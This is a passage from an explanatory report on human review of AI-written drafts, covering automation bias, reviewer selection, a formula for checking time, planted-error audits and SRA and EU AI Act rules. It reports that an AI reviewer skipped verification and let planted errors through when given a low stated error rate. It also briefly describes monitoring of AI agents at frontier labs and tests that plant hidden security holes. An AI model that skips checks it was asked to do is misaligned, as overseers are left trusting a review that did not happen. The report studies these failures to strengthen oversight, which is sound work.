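Real corrections are an especially hard test, because the newspaper's editors had missed these errors. The model did best on errors that contradicted the surrounding text and worse on those that required outside knowledge, though a web search would probably have helped with some of these. People wrote the articles, and their mistakes differ from a model's, so the result doesn't show how well software would check an AI draft. But a vendor's score on artificial errors may greatly overstate how well a tool will do on real ones.

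Scores can also be too low if the answer key is wrong. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested software that marks false passages in AI-written text. The software at least partly marked 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had labeled as false. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the missed passages as human labeling errors. That figure relies on one model's classifications, but it is a good reason to look at some examples before trusting a published catch rate.

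### Choosing what the software does

An office can rely on software alone to check a claim if it has tested the software on similar claims and can tolerate the mistakes that remain. The safest use is a lookup that needs no judgment. For example, a program can search a catalog or court database for every citation in a draft. A person then has to investigate whether a source exists only when the program can't find it, but someone still has to read the sources it does find.

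For claims that could do serious harm, software should be able to add items to the reviewer's list but not remove them. Checking a drug dose that was flagged by mistake takes the reviewer a few minutes, but a patient could receive the wrong dose if the software passes an incorrect one. In the DeepMind experiments, most of the remaining mistakes were in sentences where the AI's confidence had seemed fairly high.

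For most other claims, software is most useful for fetching evidence. It should show an exact quotation with the page number and the surrounding paragraph, and a program should confirm that the quotation appears in the source. The reviewer also needs an easy way to open the whole document, especially when checking a summary or a list. If the tool also writes an explanation, the office can hide it behind a button so the reviewer reads the quotation first.

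The third option is to hide the software's opinion until the reviewer has made a judgment. This makes most sense for experienced reviewers and for questions that no quotation can settle, such as whether a letter is too cold. Jain and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showing that people over-rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its advice. None of the experiments described in this section tested this order for reviewing drafts, so an office should try it on a small scale first.

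Working without software also has risks, because the reviewer may become less thorough over a session. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a reviewer who checked 60 AI-generated video ads with the software's findings hidden. The reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but only 12% in the last 20, and the typical time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. When the same person checked the same ads with the findings visible, the rate stayed fairly steady, between 50% and 61%. This is only one reviewer, and the higher rate could include false alarms accepted from the software, but the result suggests that people working without prompts may need shorter sessions.

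If an office does hide the software's findings, the reviewer should finish and save their corrections before opening them. They can then concentrate on the differences between the two. They should check each one against the source, because the software may have found something they missed or may be wrong.

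## Choosing reviewers and setting their task

An office has to decide who will review the drafts and how much work each correction will take, whatever software it uses. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied both questions in an experiment with 2,784 people, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports.

### Checking figures in emissions reports

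Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, one at a time. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant marked as correct or incorrect. (Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations, Scope 2 from the energy it buys and Scope 3 from the rest of its supply chain.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves and modeled the incorrect ones on mistakes language models had made with similar tables.

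They randomly varied three things:

- Some participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect, while the others only had to click.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Some participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The results cover the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

In a 2025 preprint by Beck and colleagues, people who had to type a value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. But they raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.

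So the typing made people more inclined to answer "correct", which took less work, but didn't change how well they could tell right figures from wrong ones. This is usually bad for an office, because a missed error tends to do more harm than a false alarm. The effect was small, though, and the task took only a few minutes. Beck and colleagues suggest that the effect might grow in a longer session as people get tired.

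Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The bonus averaged only 7.5 pence per person, so we can't tell from this whether larger rewards would work. Small payments did make people a little more careful in the film experiments described earlier. The result for the first three figures is more surprising, because one might expect people who had just seen three errors in a row to be wary. Some may already have had firm opinions about AI, and others may have judged each figure separately.

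Participants' attitudes toward AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered six questions about AI and automation. The more skeptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but also raised more false alarms. Participants who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the less skeptical half.

This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making reviewers more skeptical would improve their work. It also isn't a good reason to select staff by their opinions, since an office can measure how many errors they catch. But it is a reason not to leave the review entirely to people who built or chose the system. Beck and colleagues give a similar warning about AI researchers who evaluate automated systems themselves.

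### Where expertise helps

The kind of error mattered far more than the conditions that the researchers varied:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of participants who caught it |
| --- | --- |
| Mistyped number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Number that broke the rules in the instructions | 31% |

Most people can compare two numbers, but they need to understand the subject to notice that a number is of the wrong kind. Lack of knowledge also led participants to mark correct figures as wrong. Only 21% recognized that a figure for BlackBerry was correct, because this required knowing that companies can calculate the emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

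A heating engineer is a better choice than a clerk to check a claim about a boiler's safety, but either can check the date of a visit. Paying for the engineer's time makes sense only for claims that need an engineer's expertise.

Wrong suggestions can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 mammogram experiment in which very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggested rating was wrong, though they still did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones.

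*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* gives a more favorable result for experts. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI's markings, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. This is how often they rated a scan as normal when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there:

| Readers | Without the AI's markings | With the false marking |
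| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, too few to establish that very experienced readers are safe from this kind of error. Both experiments used images, but both found that inexperienced people are the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion. An office that gives the review to its newest employee may be choosing the person least able to do it.

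Even someone who gets the facts right may follow a wrong recommendation. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on breast images accompanied by risk estimates from a language model. Trainees changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate in 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but they had classified the image correctly. A reviewer should therefore check a draft's advice separately from its facts.

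### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a letter T among many Ls. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants found 58% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 40% when a tenth did. In a simulation of airport baggage screening, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

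Professionals also miss things that are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped extra cases into the ordinary work of a practice with 14 radiologists, after which about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed more cancers there than six of them did in a test where cancer was much more common. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals failed to detect rare fake IDs, and that telling people whether each decision was right didn't solve the problem.

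Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, discuss three possible causes of the effect. People may stop searching sooner, need stronger evidence before they call something a target, or be slower to turn their attention to things that look like one. Trying to make people more thorough hasn't worked well in the earlier studies the paper cites. Showing people which areas they hadn't looked at didn't help, and making them wait before answering didn't eliminate the effect.

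Becker and colleagues had more success when they mixed in extra displays that all contained a target and afterwards showed people where it was. People then found more targets in the ordinary displays, apparently because targets no longer seemed so rare. But the benefit was mostly limited to targets like those in the extra displays. If text review works the same way, practice on wrong dates won't make a reviewer much better at noticing an unsupported conclusion.

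Nobody seems to have tested whether people who check text for false statements miss more of them when such statements are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI reviewer checked more when it was given a higher error rate, but this isn't evidence about people. There are reasons to expect a similar effect in text, because a draft stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, like an X-ray image, and the reviewer has to decide when to stop looking. But the effect could be weaker for a reviewer who goes through a list of claims, which has a clearer stopping point than a picture.

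If it does apply, reviewers in a real office will probably catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers in experiments, where errors tend to be common. Four of the 18 replies to patients in Biro and colleagues' experiment were faulty, and four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong.

Better drafts would still be worth having, because fewer errors would get past review. If reviewers of text missed errors at the rates found in the visual search study, they would miss 210 errors when 1,000 claims contained 500, and 60 when they contained 100. Reducing the errors in the drafts by a factor of five would therefore reduce the missed errors by a factor of only 3.5.

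### Reminders, signals and highlighting

Qazi and colleagues combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy with a colored traffic light for each recommendation in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial with 72 physicians described earlier. The light was based on the average rating from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the prompts scored 7.6 points higher, but the true benefit could be very small. The trial also can't show which prompt helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it differed from case to case and could direct attention to the bad recommendations, while a general reminder that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell a reviewer where to look.

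This result is more encouraging than the confidence-score results in the previous section, perhaps because the ratings came from several models. Three models may easily detect an error that researchers planted in another model's advice, but they are less likely to detect a mistake they would all make themselves, and a green light on such a mistake could do harm. The physicians were also diagnosing cases rather than correcting drafts.

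MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested highlighting on a task closer to ordinary office work. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports that 140 Accenture research professionals had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, describes the three kinds of marking:

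- Purple for text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information.
- Orange for statements that might be untrue.
- Blue for information from the prompt that was missing from the output, which appeared below the text.

One group saw all three colors, another saw only the colors for possible errors and omissions, and a third saw none. Seeing all three colors helped people find more errors and omissions but made them slower. The researchers concluded that marking only the possible errors and omissions gave the best balance between accuracy and speed.

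Neither article reports how many errors each group found or how long they took, so we can't judge how large the benefit was. Chakraborty is Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Accenture sponsors some of the coverage in Fortune, which published the article. The highlighting came from a hypothetical tool, and a real one might mark the wrong passages. A tool that lists missing items at least alerts reviewers to something they can't see in the draft.

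Participants in all three groups were about equally likely to say they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors. It could also mean that the highlighting helped them with that one task without teaching them anything. In that case, an office would have to keep using the highlighting to keep the benefit.

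### Why people skip checks at work

In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz studied what they call AI complacency, the tendency to deliberately neglect to check an AI's output. In six experiments, 1,370 people imagined that they worked in a service job and decided whether to use something an AI had written.

In the first experiment, the AI had written four social media posts for a clothing store. One wrongly said the store was open 24 hours a day, and another promised free shipping on all orders when only orders over $50 qualified. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. Others read that they were responsible only for basic checks and that no manager would look at the posts.

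People who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent, and complacent people were more likely to accept the false posts. Le and Kunz found a similar pattern among 160 retail workers who reviewed a summary of customer feedback. The summary included a claim that customers liked the choice of colors, which none of the comments had mentioned.

In later experiments on working conditions, the link between low accountability and complacency was strongest when people had both a complicated procedure to follow and several other urgent tasks. When people's work depended on their colleagues' work, complacent people were also less willing to check the AI's output. They may have assumed that someone else would do it.

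These results are weaker evidence than the number of experiments suggests. The main analyses used how accountable people said they felt, not the instructions researchers randomly assigned. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever they are told. Among the retail workers, feelings of accountability explained only 6% of the variation in complacency. The experiments also didn't involve real customers or managers.

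The last experiment compared two ways of judging employees. An AI had drafted a letter that blamed a customer's power supply for a broken television, although the diagnostic report pointed to a possible manufacturing defect. More complacent employees were more willing to use the letter when the company judged them on whether they followed its procedure, but complacency made no significant difference when it judged them on the outcome.

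Le and Kunz recommend making employees accountable for outcomes, but on average the people held accountable in this way were not significantly less ready to use the faulty letter. The experiment does illustrate the danger that a reviewer will complete every box on a form without reading the source. An office can reduce this danger by asking reviewers for evidence, such as the words in the source that support a claim, instead of a tick.

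### What a second reader adds

Suppose a draft report contains 90 errors and each of two reviewers catches a third of the errors. The first reviewer catches 30. If their misses are independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second, the second catches a third of the remaining 60. Together they catch 50, or 56%:

1 − (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9

In practice, people tend to miss the same errors, because some are hard for everyone. Suppose 45 of the 90 errors are ones that neither reviewer has the knowledge to recognize, and each reviewer catches two-thirds of the other 45. Each still catches 30 alone, but the second adds only 10. The table also shows the two extremes:

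| How the reviewers' catches overlap | Second reviewer adds | Total caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both catch exactly the same errors | 0 | 30 (33%) |
| Neither can recognize half of the errors | 10 | 40 (44%) |
| Their misses are independent | 20 | 50 (56%) |
| They catch entirely different errors | 30 | 60 (67%) |

A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they have different knowledge or a different task. A second clerk with no training in emissions accounting would probably have missed many of the same rule-based errors as the first, whereas an accountant might have caught them. One reviewer could also check claims against the sources while the other looks for omissions. Litvak found something similar with software. Different systems caught partly different errors, and together they found more than the best one did alone.

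A second reader may not help much with rare errors. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it didn't. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a paper on people who label examples for AI systems, warns that the bias isn't random, so combining several people's answers doesn't remove it. If every reviewer expects a draft to be correct, they may all overlook the same mistake.

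Reviewers may also relax because they know someone else will read the draft. If the two readers catch errors independently, the benefit of the second reader would disappear if each person's catch rate fell from 33% to about 18%. Two readers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly marks a different 5% of the correct passages, someone has to check 10% of them.

Adding software sometimes works better than adding a second reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers. They also had 44% less reading to do. But researchers had tested this AI thoroughly on one narrow task, and the radiologists weren't checking model-written text.

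### Dividing the work

Suppose the housing office wants to review letters about heating safety. It could arrange the work like this:

1. A clerk who had no part in choosing the software reads the engineer's note and lists the important facts before opening the draft.
2. The clerk checks the draft and copies the supporting words from the note for every claim, whether the claim is right or wrong.
3. A heating engineer checks the technical claims and the safety advice, without seeing the clerk's marks.
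4. A named manager compares the two sets of corrections, settles any disagreements and approves the letter.

The clerk reads the note first because, as Columbia DBMI reports, people tend to defer more to an AI when they see its answer before forming their own. Similarly, the clerk's marks are hidden from the engineer, who might otherwise concentrate on the marked passages and trust the rest.

If reviewers have to copy the source for every claim, approving a claim takes about as much work as rejecting it. Beck and colleagues suggest another way, with some people judging whether the figures are correct and others supplying the corrections. This suits a large operation, but in a small office the handover might take longer than the correction. Copying also takes time, so the office may have to check fewer claims. It shouldn't simply add the extra work to the clerk's other urgent tasks.

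The manager answers for the letter, so that neither reviewer can assume the other is responsible. This is fair only if the manager has access to the engineer's note, enough time to read it and the authority to delay the letter. A manager who has to approve 200 letters in an afternoon has little chance of preventing an error.

Nobody has tested this whole arrangement. It would be excessive for an appointment reminder, which one clerk can send after checking the name, date and address against the booking.

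## Deciding how much to check and testing whether the review works

An office has to decide how long to spend checking each draft. Ten minutes is probably too long for an appointment reminder and much too short for a court filing. In *Counting the Bandages*, an October 2026 paper, the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo approaches this decision with mathematics that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s to plan searches.

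### A formula for checking time

The calculation needs four numbers:

- q, the share of drafts that contain an error
- k, the average time it takes to find an error if there is one
- R, the time it takes to repair an error
- c, the cost of an escaped error, in minutes of work for whoever has to deal with it

The best checking time follows in five steps:

1. Suppose that a reviewer who hasn't yet found the error is equally likely to find it in any given minute. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then 1 − exp(−V/k). If k is 5 minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.
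2. The expected cost of a draft is the checking time, plus q × R if the reviewer finds the error or q × c if not, each weighted by its chance.
3. The first moments of checking save q × (c − R) / k minutes for every minute spent. Checking therefore pays only if q is higher than a threshold, q0 = k / (c − R).
4. The saving shrinks as checking continues, because the reviewer has probably already found any error. It falls to one minute per minute spent when V = k × ln(q/q0), so the reviewer should stop there.
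5. At that point the chance of having missed an error is q0/q. The share of all drafts that go out wrong is q × q0/q, which is simply q0.

Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and letting one through is as bad as losing 600 minutes (ten hours). The threshold, below which further checking isn't worth the time, is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes, and about 0.85% of drafts will still go out with an error.

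Reviewers rarely know the true error rate, so they have to act on what they believe. Here is what happens if the rate is really 10%:

| Reviewer's belief about the error rate | Checking time per draft | Drafts sent with an error | Average total cost per draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.85% | None | 10% | 60 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% | 52 minutes |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18 minutes |
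| 100% | 23.9 minutes | 0.08% | 25 minutes |

A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% when it is 10% seems about 12 minutes faster per draft than one who knows the true rate, but the office spends 33 minutes more per draft once repairs and escaped errors are counted. Overestimating the rate by the same factor of ten adds only 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure should therefore assume that the drafts are worse than they seem.

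A better language model saves checking time without reducing escaped errors. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5%, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 to 8.9 minutes, but 0.85% of drafts would still go out with an error. That share would fall only if the error rate dropped below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer would no longer check drafts.

Making errors easier to find reduces both review time and the share of drafts that go out with errors. If the office halved k to 2.5 minutes, for example by requiring a page number for every claim, the reviewer would need 7.9 minutes per draft and 0.42% of drafts would go out with errors.

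The right amount of checking also depends heavily on the stakes. If an escaped error wasted only an hour, checking these drafts wouldn't save time overall, but if it wasted 100 hours, the reviewer should spend 24 minutes on each one. Time is a poor measure of an injury to a patient, so a clinic might instead choose the share of wrong drafts it can tolerate and use that in place of q0. To let through only one wrong draft in 1,000, the reviewer in the example would need 23 minutes per draft.

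### Where the assumptions may fail

The formula assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that the reviewer never raises false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check and doesn't stop at the first error. This last assumption makes little difference, since without it 0.77% of drafts in the example would go out with an error instead of 0.85%.

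Another assumption is that the reviewer wants to minimize the total cost, including the cost to other people. But a clerk whose manager counts only finished letters has little reason to spend 12 minutes preventing a problem that another department will have to fix.

The most doubtful assumption is that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. Most people in the experiment on emissions reports missed the figures that broke the rules in the instructions, and more time might not have helped them. Suppose the reviewer in our example could recognize only half of the errors. Even with the best checking time, 5.8% of drafts would go out with an error. In that case a better language model would help, since halving its error rate to 5% would lower that share to 3.3%.

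Errors may also become harder to find as systems improve. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested people on faces that recognition software had wrongly matched. At the software's strictest setting, which allows about one false match in 100,000 comparisons, people detected less than half as many of the false matches as they did at looser settings. The same could happen with written drafts. If a new language model halved the error rate to 5% but doubled the time needed to find an error, the reviewer would spend slightly less time checking (10.8 minutes) and miss twice as many errors.

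Lijo also tried other assumptions about how quickly people find errors. The formula for checking time no longer held, but trusting the drafts too much still never made a reviewer check for longer or let fewer errors through. This result is more trustworthy than the exact checking times because it doesn't depend on a particular detection curve.

### The only test so far used AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the predictions on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from company filings. The model could look up one figure at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures saved time overall if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

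In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model missed none of the errors. When they gave the rate as 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. Based on the stated times for lookups and missed errors, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labelled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

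The test supports the prediction that too much trust makes a review faster and worse. It doesn't support the formula for checking time, because the model almost never checked only some of the figures. When it had the true error rate, it looked up either none or all nine in 96% of reviews. Checking all nine also caught every planted error, so the test couldn't show whether the share of errors missed stays constant as drafts improve.

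To test the formula on people, researchers could give reviewers several batches of drafts with different error rates, tell them the true rates and the cost of a mistake, and record how long they check and what they miss. Three results would count against it:

- Checking time doesn't rise by a similar amount each time the error rate doubles (about 3.5 minutes in our example).
- Fewer errors escape when the drafts improve, even though the reviewers know the rate and still have reason to check.
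- Reviewers who believe that the error rate is lower than it is work faster and miss no more errors than those who know the truth. This would contradict the general result as well as the formula.

Some existing data fit the formula poorly. In the visual search study described in the previous section, people missed so many common targets that, according to the formula, they should have stopped searching altogether when targets were rare, but they still found 40% of the rare ones. This isn't a fair test, though, because nobody had given them penalties to minimize.

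For now, the formula is useful for comparing kinds of documents and for seeing how much its result depends on the reviewer's beliefs, but an office shouldn't use it to set time limits for reviews.

### Is a faster review worth it?

A simpler calculation needs no theory about how people search. Lijo defines the break-even cost of an escaped error as the time saved per task divided by the number of extra errors per task. If a language model saves 18 minutes per document but lets through 3 more errors per 100 documents, the break-even cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes (ten hours). The model saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than that to fix.

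The same division can show whether a hurried review is worth it. The reviewer who wrongly believed the error rate was 1% saved about 12.3 minutes per draft, including repair time, and let through 7.6 more errors per 100 drafts. That is about 160 minutes saved for each additional escaped error. An escaped error in that example loses 600 minutes, so the hurried review was not worth it.

Lijo also applied this to the experiment with Boston Consulting Group consultants, on the business problem that the researchers had chosen to mislead GPT-4:

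| Consultants | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

So GPT-4 was worth using on this problem only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. That seems unlikely for advice that a client has already acted on. The result doesn't apply to the tasks that suited GPT-4.

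Review time also limits how much faster a language model can make the work. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a 2025 test based on real professional tasks, it said that leading models could complete them roughly 100 times faster than experts. That figure counts only the time the model takes. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes for a task, GPT-5 needed about 4.5, and reviewing its work took an expert 109. If someone reviews every draft, the work can't be more than about 3.6 times faster:

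404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.56

This would be the speedup if no draft ever needed fixing. If an expert instead redid every draft not rated better than the expert's own work, which was 61% of them, the speedup would be only 1.12. Newer models need fewer corrections, but even perfect, instant drafts couldn't raise the speedup above 3.7 unless the review became faster. The 109 minutes is how long experts took to grade the work for the test, so an ordinary review might take more or less time.

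A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that the business case for AI often depends on speed, so a firm may give up the review that would make it safe. It advises firms to work out the cost of review before promising clients much lower fees. An office can avoid this mistake by recording how long its reviews take for a few weeks before it sets a budget.

### Planting errors in real work

Every calculation so far depends on numbers that an office doesn't have, such as how many errors its reviewers miss. It can find out by planting errors:

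1. Check some real drafts thoroughly against their sources, correct them and keep these clean copies.
2. Make one change in each of several drafts. Include wrong numbers, invented details, missing warnings, dropped qualifications and unsuitable changes of tone.
3. Mix the altered drafts with clean ones in the reviewer's normal work, and record the reviewing time.
4. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrects it. Count false alarms in the clean drafts.
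5. Have someone other than the reviewer keep a list of the altered drafts and stop every one of them before it goes out.

Without the last step, the test could send a patient the wrong dose. The office should also tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when. Reviewers who discover a secret test may resent it, and those who fear punishment may mark everything that looks slightly odd.

In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the figures that belonged to another company but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds of error. An office that tests its review by planting only obvious mistakes will therefore overestimate how well the review works.

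*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends a similar procedure and adds a comparison of how many errors reviewers catch under ordinary instructions and when explicitly told to look for them. If they catch far more when told to look, they probably have the knowledge but not the time or motivation to use it. If the catch rate hardly changes, the office may need reviewers who know the subject better.

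A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Ranking two employees on samples this small would be unfair. Catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%, and an office could plant 100 errors in 20 weeks at five a week. It should keep the results for omissions and other important errors separate, even though each will then have a wider range.

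These tests are less common than one might expect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how software at companies building the most advanced AI monitors the work of AI agents and passes suspicious cases to people. It reports that nobody has published a test of those human reviewers comparable to the tests of the monitoring software. It proposes planting flaws, such as a hidden security hole in a program, and measuring the share that both the software and the people miss. An office that uses software to screen drafts should likewise test the whole process, because its reviewers may never see a draft that the software wrongly passed.

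*Human review*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. The guidance is about AI systems that make decisions about people, but the same exercises work for reviewing a language model's drafts.

### Auditing a random sample

Planted errors measure the catch rate, but not how many real errors remain in approved texts. To estimate that, someone has to check a random sample of approved texts against their sources again, more thoroughly and without seeing the first reviewer's notes. If this second check finds errors in 4 of 100 approved letters, the best estimate is that 4% of all approved letters contain an error, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 10%. The true rate may be higher because auditors miss errors too.

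The sample has to be random. *Effective supervision*, the Solicitors Regulation Authority's guidance on overseeing legal work in England and Wales, states that a supervisor who sees only a small sample should include work that the employee didn't ask them to look at. One of its fictional case studies describes a partner who looked at paralegals' work only when they asked for help with a tricky question. The firm used an outdated template for more than five years before anyone noticed, because the paralegals didn't know there was a problem to ask about.

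An office can combine the two tests to estimate how many drafts were wrong before review, using the formula from the first section in reverse. If 4% of approved letters are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of errors, about 10% of the drafts were wrong (4% / 0.4). This estimate assumes that the planted errors were about as hard to catch as real ones. With samples of 100 letters and 20 planted errors, the true figure could be far from 10%.

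To decide whether drafts need review at all, the office has to audit a random sample of them before anyone corrects them. If it audits n drafts and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold in our example therefore takes about 352 audits with no errors, or 176 hours of work at half an hour each. If one draft contains an error, the office would need about 560 audits in total, with no other errors.

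The result applies only to the kind of document in the sample. A new language model, a different prompt or a new type of source could change the error rate, so the office should test again after any of these changes. Fewer audits are enough where the stakes are lower. In Lijo's experiment, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which was enough to show that its error rate was below 4.5%, the level at which checking every figure would be worthwhile.

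### What regulators require

According to the Solicitors Journal's *SRA cautions on AI use in law*, the SRA expanded its supervision guidance to cover AI in June 2026. Under the expanded guidance, firms must make sure that AI-assisted work receives appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgment, and an authorized person must keep ultimate responsibility for it. The guidance doesn't create new standards, but the SRA will take it into account when it enforces the existing ones.

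The SRA tells firms to decide how much a supervisor should check by considering the harm a client could suffer, how much judgment the work involves and how experienced the person doing it is. It doesn't specify a number of minutes or a share of documents. The supervisor might need some awareness of every file for high-risk work, while a small sample may be enough for standardized, low-risk work.

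This advice is reasonable for people but fits language models less well. A trainee can earn lighter supervision through years of good work, but a model's good record may be a poor guide to its performance after an update. The guidance also does not allow a firm to file a court document with unchecked citations just because it samples its other work. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice published on August 17, tells solicitors to be sure that every case they cite is genuine, is relevant, has a verifiable citation and supports their argument.

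The notice also warns that supervisors may be in breach of their duties if a junior colleague's false citations reach a court without adequate review. Solicitors remain accountable for their work however they prepared it, and must be able to justify their decisions. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, some of them about inadequate supervision.

In the European Union, human review can determine whether a text needs a label. Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organization that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI was involved. It doesn't have to do so if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions are necessary. (There is a separate exemption for some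 law enforcement uses.)

The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed some other deadlines but not this one, according to the law firm Cobalt. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a grace period until December 2 covered only the machine-readable marks that providers of existing AI systems must add to their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

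The European Commission's July 20 guidelines (2026) count text as human-reviewed only if someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgment deliberately examines its substance and checks the facts. A spelling check, an automated review, a quick approval or the mere existence of an editorial policy isn't enough. If anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after approval, the exemption no longer applies. The organization must also publish the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible, and may identify them by role.

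The rule doesn't cover many of the drafts in this report. Private letters, internal documents and a consultant's advice to a client don't count as published text, so a housing office in the EU wouldn't have to label its letter to Mrs Okafor. If the office put an AI-written report about boiler safety on its website, the report would need either a label or a proper review.

Neither the SRA nor the Commission requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors. A doctor or lawyer could examine the substance of a draft conscientiously, meet the requirement and still miss most of the errors. Compliance therefore suggests that a review took place but is weak evidence that it worked.

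### What to keep on record

A signature shows only that someone approved the text. To show that a review took place, the office needs a record of what the reviewer did. For the letter to Mrs Okafor, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | The model's draft, the approved letter and the letter as sent |
| Reviewer and time | Housing clerk, 9 minutes |
| Evidence for each claim | "I'll fit a new one on 9 May", from the engineer's note |
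| Corrections and reasons | 19 May changed to 9 May to match the note; 60-degree warning added because the draft omitted it |
| Unsettled questions | Whether the technician is certified; word deleted |
| Use of software | None during the review or after approval |

Comparing the approved letter with the one that went out shows whether a person or software changed it after the review. An auditor can also quickly check a few of the quotations against the source. The review time is informative only when it is extreme. Twenty seconds for a letter with ten claims is strong evidence that the clerk didn't check them all, though nine minutes doesn't prove that the clerk was careful.

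A full record is too much to keep for every appointment reminder. The SRA expects firms to have evidence of supervision, such as emails, file notes and time records, but not a note of every informal discussion. An office could keep the full record for high-risk documents and for a random sample of the rest.

The office needs evidence from many drafts to tell whether the review worked, so it should keep the results of its planted-error tests and audits, including the number of errors missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways for AI companies to track AI-generated work, recommends recording whether people discovered each defect during the review, after the review but before use, or after use. If reviewers found 30 errors and other people later found 10 more, the catch rate was at most 75%, and probably lower because some errors may still be undiscovered.

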